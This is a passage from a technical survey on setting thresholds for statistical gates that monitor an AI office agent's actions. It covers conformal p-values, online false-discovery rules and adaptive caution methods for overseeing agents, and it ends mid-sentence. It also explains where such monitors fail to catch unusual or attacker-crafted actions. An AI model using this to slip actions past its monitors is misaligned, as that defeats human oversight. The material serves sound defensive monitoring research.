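About 46% of logs give a false-alarm rate above 1%. For the office agent this is tolerable, because even a very unlucky log results in four false alarms a day instead of two. A rate above 1% matters more when the operator has agreed to a limit with someone else, such as an auditor.

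The spread depends on how many logged actions lie near or above the threshold. Bates and colleagues note that the standard deviation, as a fraction of the target, is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. That is about 32% for the office agent and about 3% for the SVHN experiment, where 1,000 images lay above each threshold. The firm has to log four times as many actions to halve the spread.

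A calibration-conditional guarantee applies to the particular log used to set the threshold. With probability at least $1-d$ over the draw of that log, the true false-alarm rate is at most $a$. Here $d$ is the allowed chance of drawing a log for which the bound fails. To obtain this guarantee, Reehorst and Schniter search for the largest $k$ at which the Beta-distributed false-alarm rate stays below $a$ with the required confidence. For 999 actions, a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives $k = 5$, so the gate raises an alarm only above the fifth-highest logged score. Its average false-alarm rate drops to 0.5%, and 95% of logs give a rate below 0.91%. The gate also loses power, because an unusual action that ranks between sixth and tenth now passes.

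With a larger log, an operator can aim for an average false-alarm rate closer to the limit. To keep the actual rate under 5% with 90% confidence, the operator has to aim for an average of about 2% with 100 examples, 4.1% with 1,000 and 4.7% with 10,000.

Bates and colleagues give a stronger guarantee that holds for every threshold at once, so an operator can choose a threshold after looking at the scores. This guarantee reduces power further. With 1,000 examples, a 1% limit and 90% confidence, the gate can flag the top six ranks under the single-threshold procedure, but only the top four under one of their adjustments, which is based on Simes' inequality.

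They also compared marginal and conditional p-values on seven public datasets. They used an error measure meant for many decisions, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. With this rate set at 20%, switching from marginal to conditional p-values reduced the share of outliers caught from 68% to 61% for credit-card fraud and from 42% to 10% for a dataset of digits. On a third dataset, the share stayed at 98%. The stronger guarantee can therefore reduce detection very little or by a lot, depending on how well the score separates the outliers.

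The marginal bound requires only exchangeability, but the Beta distribution also requires the logged actions to be independent, and 999 actions from 40 runs are not independent. If the runs are unrelated, the firm could get 40 roughly independent examples by drawing one action at random from each run. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/41, or about 2.4%, and the bound would apply to an action drawn at random from a new run.

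### How many logged actions a bound needs

The strictest rule raises an alarm only when the new action outscores the whole log. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds $a$ only if none of the logged actions belongs to the highest-scoring fraction $a$ of ordinary actions. Each logged action falls outside that fraction with probability $1-a$, so all $n$ do so with probability $(1-a)^n$. Requiring this to be at most $d$ gives

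$$n \ge \frac{\log d}{\log(1-a)}.$$

For a limit of 1% with 95% confidence ($a = 0.01$, $d = 0.05$), the firm needs at least 299 examples. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs at least 2,995. The marginal bound requires only 99 and 999 examples, respectively, so 95% confidence for the firm's particular log takes about three times as much data. A firm with only the minimum number of examples must use the strictest rule.

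| Logged actions | Smallest possible p-value | Limit the strictest rule meets with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 999 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.03% | 0.10% |

Suppose the office agent's bank-transfer tool has only 200 logged calls, and the firm wants to compare transfers only with other transfers. A marginal bound of 1% is still possible. If the gate raises an alarm above the second-highest logged score, the average false-alarm rate is 2/201, just under 1%. But the true rate depends on which 200 calls were logged. It follows a Beta(2, 199) distribution and exceeds 2.35% for about one log in twenty. Even if the gate raises an alarm only above the highest logged score, the firm can be only 87% confident that the rate is below 1%. A target of 0.1% is impractical even as a marginal bound, because the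 smallest possible p-value is 1/201, about 0.5%, and a gate with a 0.1% threshold would never raise an alarm.

Waiting for more data helps only up to a point. At ten transfers per working day, the firm would reach 299 calls in two weeks, but reaching 2,995 would take more than a year. By then some suppliers would have changed, and the oldest transfers might no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

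### Separate calibration for each tool

A single threshold for all tools bounds the overall false-alarm rate but not the rate for each tool. Suppose the overall rate is 1%, and transfers make up 20% of ordinary actions but account for 80% of false alarms because they tend to score higher. The gate then stops 4% of ordinary transfers and only 0.25% of other ordinary actions. The people who approve payments get most of the interruptions, and the gate is more likely to miss an odd file edit because the threshold depends mostly on transfers.

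The remedy is to rank each new call only among logged calls to the same tool, such as a new transfer among logged transfers. If the calls to a tool are exchangeable with each other, the same proof bounds that tool's false-alarm rate at 1%.

Setting a separate threshold for each tool requires more data. If the 999 logged actions were spread evenly over 20 tools, each would have about 50, too few for a working 1% threshold. With 95% confidence for each tool separately, about one of the 20 could still exceed its false-alarm limit. To be 95% confident about all 20 together, the firm could divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. The formula then requires 597 calls per tool, or nearly 12,000 in total.

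Calibrating each tool separately also ignores how rarely a tool is used. A call to a tool with no logged calls has a p-value of 1 and passes, although the first use of a tool is one of the clearest departures from past behaviour. A firm that calibrates by tool therefore needs an extra rule, such as escalating every call to a tool with too few logged calls, and the 1% bound does not cover alarms from that rule. As a compromise, the firm can group similar tools, such as those that move money, before looking at the scores. Each group then has more data than a single tool, but the false-alarm rate may again differ between tools in the same group.

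### Combining several scores

Because the p-value keeps the false-alarm bound for any score, research has concentrated on scores with more power, often by combining several.

*iDECODe* uses a model trained on ordinary images to recognise how a picture has been rotated or distorted. The model tends to do worse on unfamiliar images, so its error can be used as a score. Kaur and colleagues apply several random transformations to each image, add up the errors and compute a p-value for the sum. The randomness does not break exchangeability, because the transformations are drawn independently and in the same way for the calibration images and the new image.

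The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as the ordinary data. When the detector accepted 90% of ordinary images, using five transformations instead of one raised the share of out-of-distribution SVHN images it caught from 84% to 94%. The guarantee is marginal, which means it limits the false-alarm rate only on average. In experiments with calibration sets of 1,000 images, the average rate stayed below the target. The paper uses "FDR" for "false detection rate", which is the false-alarm probability, not the false discovery rate. A bank transfer has no obvious counterpart to rotating a photograph, so a gate would need a different score, but the p-value step would be the same.

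Adding scores works less well when they measure different things. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an example with two scores that average zero on ordinary inputs. If unusual inputs raise one score by 1 on average and lower the other by 1, the sum has the same distribution as it does for ordinary inputs, so the detector flags unusual inputs no more often than ordinary ones.

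Their method computes a separate p-value for each of $K$ scores and sorts these from smallest to largest. It raises an alarm if, for any $i$, the $i$-th smallest is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\, i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{K}\right)}.$$

One very small p-value or several moderately small ones are enough to raise an alarm. The sum of fractions in the denominator allows for any dependence between the scores. The margin $\epsilon$ allows for an unrepresentative calibration set, so that the bound holds with high probability for the particular set used, if that set is large enough.

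These allowances mean the method needs a lot of data. With eleven scores, $\epsilon = 1$ (which the paper calls conservative) and a 1% target, a single score can raise an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.015%, which is possible only with more than 6,600 logged actions. With the office agent's 999 logged actions, a new action would have to rank above every logged action on at least seven of the eleven scores to raise an alarm.

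Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images and compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and one type of neural network, a detector using only the energy score caught 73–81% of unusual images, depending on their dataset. Combining eleven scores raised this to 97–98%.

Reehorst and Schniter combine the scores before computing a single p-value. They convert each score to a value $z$ that follows a standard normal distribution for ordinary examples and tends to be negative for unusual ones. They then test the hypothesis that every $z$ has mean zero against the hypothesis that every mean is at most −0.25. A score with $z$ below −0.25 adds $-z^2/2$ to the test statistic, and any other score adds roughly $z/4$, so a few normal scores do little to cancel a strongly abnormal one.

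The formula treats the scores as independent even though they are not. This can reduce power, but the false-alarm bound still holds because the last step ranks the combined score like any other. Using more scores does not increase the number of logged actions the threshold needs. With 999 logged actions, the gate can still flag anything above the fifth-highest combined score. This approach seems the better of the two for a firm with a short log.

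Combining more scores does not always improve detection. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and a 5% false-alarm rate, a combination of 24 scores caught an average of 86% of unusual images across four datasets, compared with 82% for SupCSI, an existing detector. On CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10, the combination caught 54%, compared with 60% for SupCSI. The thresholds were set on the test set, so these rates do not measure how much the calibration-conditional threshold would reduce detection power.

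### Why these methods do not bound misses

All of the detection rates in this table are for CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, five transformations | 10% | 48.7% (CIFAR-100) | 99.97% (Places365) |
| Magesh and colleagues, eleven scores | 10% | 97.0% (ImageNet) | 98.0% (LSUN) |
| Reehorst and Schniter, 24 scores | 5% | 54.3% (CIFAR-100) | 99.3% (SVHN) |

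At the same false-alarm rate, a detector can miss half of the unusual images from one source and almost none from another. The range in the middle row is narrow partly because Magesh and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-100, where the other two methods did worst.

The proof of the false-alarm bound uses only the distribution of ordinary actions. The miss rate depends on the distribution of unusual actions. The log contains no information about that distribution, as the example of the two attackers showed, and a larger log would not add any. For any score and threshold, there are distributions of unusual actions that the gate always misses. Magesh and colleagues state that no theoretical guarantee on detection power is possible without prior information about the unusual distributions.

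The ranking argument can also bound the probability of a miss if the firm has examples of what it wants to catch. Suppose it has 99 recorded attacks and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their scores. If the next attack is exchangeable with those 99, the gate misses it with probability at most 5%. The false-alarm rate at that threshold could be anything, so the firm gets both bounds only if the score separates attacks from ordinary actions well enough. Exchangeability is also much harder to defend for attacks than for invoices, because an attacker who knows about the gate will try something unlike the recorded attacks.

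## False-alarm control over a long series of actions

A gate that stops 1% of ordinary actions will interrupt a large share of the runs it monitors. If false alarms are independent, a run of 50 ordinary actions has a $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%, chance of at least one. For the office agent's day of 200 ordinary actions, the chance is 86.6%.

In a larger deployment, most alarms will also be false. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. The gate raises about 100 false alarms and at most one true one. A better score could make the true alarm more likely, but it could not add a second. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reports simulations of series of 1,000 tests, each at a 5% threshold. When 1% of the null hypotheses were false, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms reached 65%.

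The 1% bound for a single action still holds in both examples. It also limits the expected number of false alarms to 1% of the ordinary actions, because expectations add up even when the actions depend on each other. This is enough for a firm that only wants to know how many reviews to budget for, but limiting how often whole runs are interrupted, or what share of alarms are false, requires further theory.

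### Error rates for a whole series

Let $V$ be the number of false alarms so far and $R$ the number of all alarms. An operator could try to limit any of four quantities:

- The familywise error rate is the probability of even one false alarm, $P(V \ge 1)$.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, $E[V/\max(R,1)]$.
- The FDR with decaying memory is the same share, except that an alarm from $k$ actions ago counts only $\delta^k$, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1.
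- The long-run average is the number of false alarms divided by the number of actions, over a long enough period.

The familywise rate suits a single run of limited length, and the office agent's log of 999 actions is just large enough for it. The strictest threshold has a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per ordinary action, so the probability of any false alarm in 50 actions is at most 50 times that, or 5%. This bound holds however the actions depend on each other, as long as each action, considered alone, is exchangeable with the log. The familywise rate is too strict for a series without a fixed end, because any constant threshold will eventually produce a false alarm.

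The false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false, is closer to what reviewers care about. But when nothing unusual happens, it is just as strict as a limit on the chance of any false alarm. If every action is ordinary, every alarm is false, so the false share is 1 as soon as the gate raises one. A 5% limit on FDR then allows at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. FDR is also an average, and Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the actual share in one dataset can be well above it. Their bounds on the actual share hold with high probability at every threshold, but they apply to a whole batch of actions.

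For an agent that runs for months, the decaying-memory version probably describes the reviewers' experience best. Under ordinary FDR, 95 correct alarms in spring would allow five false ones in a row in summer. The long-run average is a reasonable way to limit workload, but it allows every alarm to be false as long as alarms are rare.

For each of these rates, what counts as a false alarm depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the action is ordinary, most alarms can be for harmless new actions even at a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%, because those alarms count as correct.

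### Spending an error budget

The usual way to limit FDR is to collect all the p-values and then choose a threshold for the whole batch. This doesn't work for a pending payment, because the decision can't wait for later p-values. Online rules instead set the threshold $\alpha_t$ for action $t$ using only past decisions, and raise an alarm if $p_t \le \alpha_t$.

The simplest online rule, alpha-spending, gives each action a share of a fixed error budget as its threshold. If all the thresholds add up to 5%, the familywise error rate is at most 5%. Because the budget never grows, the thresholds must shrink towards zero.

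**Alpha-investing**, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, lets the gate regain budget when it raises an alarm. A test at threshold $\alpha_t$ reduces the budget by $\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$ if it raises no alarm, and an alarm adds 5 percentage points when the target is 5%. A gate that starts with a budget of 5% can run four tests at a threshold of 1% without an alarm, and then has slightly too little left for a fifth. The next alarm would add enough for about five more. Alarms add budget because each one increases the total number of alarms, so more of them can be false within the same target share. The original rule controls only the marginal FDR, $E[V]/E[\max(R,1)]$, which is a ratio of averages and can differ from the average ratio.

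Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, proposed two rules that control FDR itself, at least at the times of alarms. The first is **LOND**, in which the threshold depends on the number of alarms so far, $R_{t-1}$:

$$\alpha_t = \beta_t\,(R_{t-1}+1), \qquad \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \cdots = \alpha.$$

This works because false alarms at action $t$ add at most $\beta_t$ in expectation to the final false share, and the $\beta_t$ add up to $\alpha$. A false alarm at action $t$ brings the number of alarms to $R_{t-1}+1$, so it adds at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ to that share. Its probability is at most $\beta_t(R_{t-1}+1)$, and multiplying the two gives the bound $\beta_t$. The argument requires an ordinary action's p-value to remain valid given the number of earlier alarms.

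If the weights are proportional to $1/t^2$ and the target is 5%, then $\beta_t = 0.0304/t^2$. The threshold is 3% for the first action, 0.76% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. After 999 actions without an alarm, it is about 3 in 100 million. Since the smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, the firm would need about 33 million calibration examples to raise an alarm at that point. With the office agent's 999 calibration examples, the gate cannot raise an alarm after the fifth action unless one of the first five raises one.

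**LORD**, their second rule, restarts the sequence of weights after each alarm. If the first alarm occurs at action 1,000, LOND only doubles its tiny threshold for the next action, while LORD returns to 3%. Restarting helps if unusual actions come in clusters. An improved version, LORD++, adds a new sequence of thresholds for each alarm and keeps the earlier ones. The sum of all thresholds so far stays at or below $\alpha\max(R,1)$.

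**SAFFRON** saves budget by estimating how many actions are ordinary. In its usual setting, it deducts nothing for a p-value of 0.5 or less and twice the action's threshold for a larger one. An ordinary action has a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so on average it uses budget equal to its threshold, while unusual actions tend to use none. **ADDIS** also ignores the largest p-values and doubles those it keeps. This helps if ordinary actions have larger p-values than the theory assumes, which would otherwise make the gate more cautious than necessary.

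The newest rules replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and the gate raises an alarm if the e-value reaches $1/\alpha_t$. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents two such rules, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON. In e-LORD, each action receives a fraction of the remaining budget, multiplied by $R_{t-1}+1$. Unlike in LORD, an alarm never refills the budget. Zhang and colleagues left out the refill because, when errors are strongly correlated, one false alarm makes the next more likely, and refilling the budget would allow a series of them.

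| Rule | Controls | Dependence it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Familywise rate, and so FDR | Any |
| Alpha-investing | Marginal FDR | Each ordinary p-value is valid given past decisions |
| LOND | FDR | Valid given the number of past alarms; any dependence if $\beta_t$ is divided by $1 + \frac12 + \cdots + \frac1t$ |
| LORD++, SAFFRON | FDR | Independence, or a technical form of positive dependence |
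| LORD++, SAFFRON | Marginal FDR | Each ordinary p-value is valid given past decisions |
| ADDIS | FDR | Independence |
| e-LOND | FDR | Any |
| e-LORD, e-SAFFRON | FDR | Each ordinary e-value averages at most 1 given past decisions |

LOND's correction for dependence divides the threshold at action 1,000 by about 7.5, which raises the number of calibration examples needed from 33 million to nearly 250 million. E-values don't reduce the need for data. If an e-value depends only on an action's rank among 1,000, it can't exceed 1,000, so it can't trigger an alarm at any threshold below 0.1%.

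### When almost every action is ordinary

The collapse of the thresholds during a long quiet period is called alpha-death. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the biggest practical obstacle to using FDR rules for anomaly detection, where anomalies typically make up less than 1% of the data.

Weights that fall more slowly than $1/t^2$ make the later thresholds somewhat higher, so later alarms need fewer calibration examples. The default weights for LORD are proportional to $\log(\max(t,2))/(t\,e^{\sqrt{\log t}})$. If the whole 5% is available as the starting budget, the threshold at action 1,000 is about 2 in a million, and an alarm there requires about half a million calibration examples. The early thresholds are lower because the total budget is unchanged. With 999 logged actions and these weights,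 the gate could raise an alarm only on the first action.

If the operator knows the length of the series, it can divide the budget evenly. For 1,000 actions, each action's threshold is then 0.005%, which requires 19,999 examples.

Whatever the weights, LORD++ requires the thresholds to add up to at most 5% of the number of alarms (or 5% in total before the first alarm). With 10,000 actions and one alarm, the average threshold can't exceed 5 in a million. To keep the average at 1%, the gate would have to raise 2,000 alarms. SAFFRON and ADDIS help little here. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON detected more than LORD++ once over 5% of the null hypotheses were false. Rebjock and colleagues put the useful range much higher, typically above 50%, and found all three rules about equally poor when anomalies were rare.

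Their solution is decaying memory, in which old alarms and old tests gradually lose weight. The gate's threshold can then have a minimum that doesn't depend on the time since the last alarm. They add a constant $\eta$ to the denominator of the false share, which makes the minimum $\alpha\eta(1-\delta)$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $\eta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.99$, it is 0.05%, which a conformal p-value can reach with 1,999 calibration examples. A smaller $\eta$ gives a stricter guarantee and a lower minimum. An earlier proposal for decaying memory suspended decisions whenever the threshold became too low. During a suspension, a gate would have to let every action through or hold every action up.

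| Method, at a 5% target | Threshold at action 1,000 after no alarms | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| LOND, weights $1/t^2$, any dependence | 0.0000004% | nearly 250 million |
| LOND, weights $1/t^2$ | 0.000003% | 33 million |
| Default LORD weights | 0.0002% | about 500,000 |
| Equal shares of a known 1,000 actions | 0.005% | 19,999 |
| Decaying memory, $\delta = 0.99$, $\eta = 1$ | 0.05% | 1,999 |

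Rebjock and colleagues tested the rules on artificial series of 20,000 observations, with the share of anomalies ranging from 0.01% to 90%. As anomalies became rare, the power of the ordinary rules fell rapidly towards zero, while the decaying versions still detected a substantial fraction of the anomalies. Precision, the share of alarms that were true, fell.

At 10,000 actions a day, most alarms can be false even though the guarantee holds. A minimum threshold of 0.05% allows about five false alarms a day, against at most one true alarm. But with $\delta = 0.99$, the calculation mainly covers the last hundred or so actions. Most stretches of that length contain no alarms and count as having a false share of zero, which keeps the average below 5%. The guarantee therefore comes closer to limiting how often false alarms occur than to ensuring that most alarms are true. In practice, a firm would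 get much the same result from a fixed threshold of 0.05%. Rebjock and colleagues likewise found that their rules and fixed thresholds gave similar combinations of power and precision. They claim that the advantage of their rules is that the user can choose a target without labelled data.

Results on real data are hard to apply to a gate because the test sets contain so many anomalies. Rebjock and colleagues used server-monitoring data in which 4.16% of time points were anomalous. On this data, neither the ordinary nor the decaying rules controlled ordinary FDR very precisely, though decaying-memory FDR stayed closer to its target. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* set the share of anomalies at about 10% to get enough detections for a comparison.

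### Dependence between an agent's p-values

Conformal p-values computed from the same log depend on each other even if the actions are independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this as the main difficulty in controlling FDR for outliers, and derives the form of this dependence so that existing batch methods can be used. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes using such p-values in online rules, but cautions that strict validity in multiple testing depends on how the p-values are related.

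The effect of a shared log is largest at strict thresholds. If an ordinary action has just outscored all 999 logged actions, the log probably contains too few high scores, and the probability that the next ordinary action also outscores them all is 2/1,001, or about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Several of the rules require p-values that are valid given past decisions, and this p-value is not. Robertson and colleagues note that if p-values are too small by at most a factor of $1+\epsilon$ at every threshold, FDR grows by at most the same factor, so a 50% error could raise FDR from a 5% target to at most 7.5%. Bates and colleagues show that an error this large is quite possible at a 1% threshold even with 1,600 calibration examples, and the relative error is usually larger at the much lower thresholds that online rules use.

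The agent's behaviour creates a more serious dependence. Suppose it edits an odd but legitimate file ten times in a row, and each edit gets a very high score. Under LORD, the first false alarm adds to the error budget, which raises the p-value thresholds and makes false alarms on the other nine edits more likely. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the FDR guarantee to positive dependence between nearby tests. Rebjock and colleagues control marginal FDR under any kind of local dependence by waiting $L$ steps before an alarm can raise later thresholds, where $L$ is the distance over which p-values affect each other. For a sensor, $L$ might be the length of the forecast's input window, but an email that an agent reads at step 3 can affect a payment at step 300, so $L$ may have to cover the agent's whole run.

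### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, avoids assumptions about dependence by correcting the threshold after every mistake. They designed it for prediction sets, which are ranges of plausible answers that should contain the true one with a given frequency. The same idea can control a gate's false alarms. Let $q_t$ be the threshold for a score between 0 and 1, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the gate raises a false alarm on action $t$ and 0 otherwise. The gate then sets

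$$q_{t+1} = q_t + g\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $g$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $g = 0.05$, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495, and every other action lowers it by 0.0005. It takes 99 actions without a false alarm to undo the effect of one.

The bound follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ actions, the threshold has moved by $g$ times the number of false alarms in excess of $\alpha T$. It can't rise above $1+g$, because once it passes 1 no score can trigger an alarm. The average false-alarm rate is therefore at most $\alpha + (1+g-q_1)/(gT)$. With $q_1 = 0.9$, this bound is 2.5% after 200 actions and 1.1% after 3,000. The proof doesn't assume exchangeability or any probability distribution, so the bound holds even if the firm's business changes or the agent's actions depend on the gate's earlier decisions.

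However, the bound guarantees little about any particular action. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the error probability at a single step may differ substantially from $\alpha$ even when the data are independent and identically distributed. It also shows that errors can be concentrated among the cases a user acts on. For a gate, a 1% average over all actions could mean that every alarm is false. The paper's method, OnlineSCI, updates the threshold only when the gate raises an alarm and controls the share of alarms that are false. In an illustration with 20 images, it raised eight alarms, one of them false, while LORD++, SAFFRON and a version of LORD with feedback raised none. Like adaptive conformal inference, it assumes that the truth becomes known after each decision.

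Conformal decision theory, introduced by Lekeufack and colleagues (2024), applies the same update to the consequences of decisions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses it to oversee agents. The system receives several candidate actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. The agent rates each action's usefulness, and a group of weaker models (the overseers) also scores each action. The system then subtracts a penalty from each usefulness rating. The penalty is a caution level $\lambda$ times the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for the default. The system executes the action with the highest result, observes the loss (a number from 0 to 1 that measures the harm) and raises or lowers $\lambda$ in the same way as $q_t$ above.

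If $\bar\lambda$ is a caution level high enough to force the safe default everywhere, the average loss after $T$ actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/g + 1}{T}.$$

This bounds the harm from actions the system lets through, so it limits harmful misses. It does not limit false alarms, because a system that always chose the default would satisfy the bound.

Overman and Bayati tested the method in text-based adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% for avoidable violations led to actual rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, versus 21.5% without oversight. The average reward rose from 39.5 at the strictest target to 55.5 at the loosest, compared with 54.0 without oversight. Violation rates also stayed near their targets in a software-repair test. These results are better than the theorem guarantees for runs this short. With the game's step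 size of 0.1 and a starting caution of 0, even a $\bar\lambda$ of 0.8 would add 9 percentage points to the bound after 100 actions.

A long-run average is a poor limit for irreversible harm. For an office agent that takes 200 actions a day, a 0.1% target permits one fully harmful action every five days, indefinitely. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and present it as a complement to monitoring individual actions.

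### Feedback from blocked and allowed actions

Both methods require feedback on the gate's decisions, and each decision affects what feedback is available. If the gate blocks a payment and nobody reviews the decision, there is no record of whether the payment was legitimate, so the method can't compute $e_t$. If the gate allows the payment, a fraud may be discovered weeks later or never. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of at most $D$ actions adds only $D/T$ to their bound, but this doesn't cover harm that nobody discovers.

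Escalating every alarm to a reviewer solves the problem for false alarms. Only an alarm can be a false alarm, so the reviewer's verdicts provide all the feedback the first update needs. The reviewer will usually judge whether the action should be permitted, which changes the null hypothesis from "ordinary" to "permitted", probably the more useful one. The bound then depends on the reviewer's judgement. The testers in Anthropic's study, who let most dangerous commands through, would have labelled most correct alarms as false, which would have raised the threshold.

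People also have to check some of the actions that raised no alarm to estimate misses. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) propose such a method for classifiers in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*. They use "false positive" to mean an out-of-distribution input that the detector accepts as ordinary, which is called a miss here. They note that detectors on a standard image benchmark miss between 60% and 96% of out-of-distribution inputs when set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

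At first, experts label every input. The method estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping this sum under the limit. From then on, experts label all flagged inputs and a random fraction $p$ of the others. Each miss found in the random sample counts $1/p$ times to account for unchecked inputs. If inputs are independent and their distributions don't change, then with high probability the true miss rate stays under the limit once enough out-of-distribution examples have arrived.

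The wait could be impractically long for an agent. With a 5% limit on misses, 95% confidence and a search over 100 thresholds, the published formula for the margin requires about 15,500 confirmed out-of-distribution examples before any input can go unreviewed. At the earlier example's rate of 88 new actions a month (80 harmless and 8 harmful), people would have to review every agent action for nearly 15 years. A smaller margin would shorten the wait, but it would still be inversely proportional to the share of inputs that are out-of-distribution.

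*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback to improve the online FDR rules. LORD++ deducts from its error budget for every test because it has no information about which actions are ordinary. Once a reviewer confirms that an alarm was correct, the new method returns the amount deducted for that test, since the test couldn't have produced a false alarm. The method works with delayed feedback and with feedback on alarms only. A conformal version also updates the calibration set as feedback shows which actions were ordinary, which makes the p-values of ordinary actions independent and controls marginal FDR.

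The refund is small when unusual actions are rare. If the gate raises a correct alarm at a threshold of 2 in a million, the reviewer's confirmation returns 2 millionths to the budget, while LORD++ has already added as much as 5% for the alarm itself. The method should help more where unusual actions are common and thresholds are high. For an agent that rarely does anything unusual, the updated calibration set may help more than the refund. But if reviewers give feedback only on alarms, they would add only the ordinary actions that the gate had stopped, which are not a representative sample.

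## Detectors that need batches, long streams or retraining

Every threshold described so far depends on a log of ordinary actions, and logs go out of date. Many detectors can detect this by testing whether an agent's recent actions, taken together, still come from the same distribution as the log. Some of these detectors have a proven false-alarm bound. But a gate has to determine whether a single pending payment is unusual, and these tests don't do that.

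A valid test for changes in the stream is not a valid test of each payment. If the firm takes on foreign suppliers in January, a good test will raise an alarm after some number of foreign invoices. The invoice that triggers the alarm may be a domestic one with a slightly above-average score, which arrived when the evidence had almost reached the alarm threshold. And if the agent pays a thief once among 200 ordinary actions, the stream as a whole barely changes, so the test will probably raise no alarm.

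### Testing a batch of actions

A two-sample test compares two sets of examples, here the log and a recent batch, under the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. A simple version for the office agent would count how many of the day's 200 actions score above the log's 95th percentile and raise an alarm at 16 or more. If nothing has changed, the expected count is 10 and the chance of an alarm is 4.4% (treating the percentile as exact and the actions as independent). If the agent's habits change so that 10% of its actions score that high, the test raises an alarm on about 86% of days. A single fraudulent payment adds at most one to the count, which raises the chance of an alarm from 4.4% to at most 7.6%.

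Shrinking the batch doesn't help, because a rank-based two-sample test on a single action reduces to the conformal p-value. A batch adds power by pooling actions, so that power only applies to changes that many of them share.

Other two-sample tests check for differences of any kind. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between a score's cumulative distributions in the two sets. Kernel tests compare how similar examples are within each set with how similar they are across the sets. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) describes kernel tests as sensitive to broad classes of change but potentially compute-intensive on a live stream, because the standard versions compare examples in pairs.

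A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to distinguish logged actions from recent ones, then measures its accuracy on examples held back from training. If the two distributions are the same, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 100 held-back actions from each set, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if the classifier labels at least 113 of the 200 correctly. The recent actions that the classifier identified most easily might then suggest to the firm what had changed, but the 5% false-alarm rate applies only to the verdict on the whole batch.

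*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), an early comparison of such tests on images, reduced each image to a smaller set of numbers, such as a classifier's outputs, and then ran two-sample tests on those numbers. Here too, each test result applied to a whole sample of images.

### Detectors that retrain a model

Some detectors rely on extra training. In outlier exposure, the developer trains a model on ordinary examples and a large set of other data that stands in for outliers, so that the model learns to be less confident on the outlier data. Nearly all the extra work happens before deployment, and each decision then takes one pass through one model. An ensemble scores an action by how much several separately trained models disagree. With five models, this requires five rounds of training and five passes for every proposed action.

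Both methods score a single action, so the firm can rank that score against its log and keep the 1% bound. They conflict with the no-retraining requirement only if the firm has to retrain them for each new task. Retraining also changes the scores, so the firm would have to rescore its calibration set each time.

Detectron, a method for classifiers, trains new models on each batch it judges. Each new model is trained to agree with the deployed one on the original training data and disagree with it as often as possible on the batch. These aims conflict if the batch resembles the training data, so disagreement stays low, but the new model can disagree more often on unfamiliar data. The method raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than on ordinary batches of the same size.

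To judge payments one at a time, the firm would have to train at least one new model for each action, or at least 200 a day for the office agent, and each payment would have to wait for the training to finish. The firm would probably learn little, because a flexible model can usually be trained to change its answer on a single example, whether or not that example is familiar.

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

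A firm that runs a batch test at the 5% significance level every day should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. A test martingale is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and does not grow on average while the null hypothesis holds. The firm can check it after every action, for as long as it likes, without this build-up of false alarms.

The usual way to picture it is as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. Before each action, the gambler picks a bet $b_t$, which assigns a payoff to every possible score $x_t$. After the action, the wealth becomes

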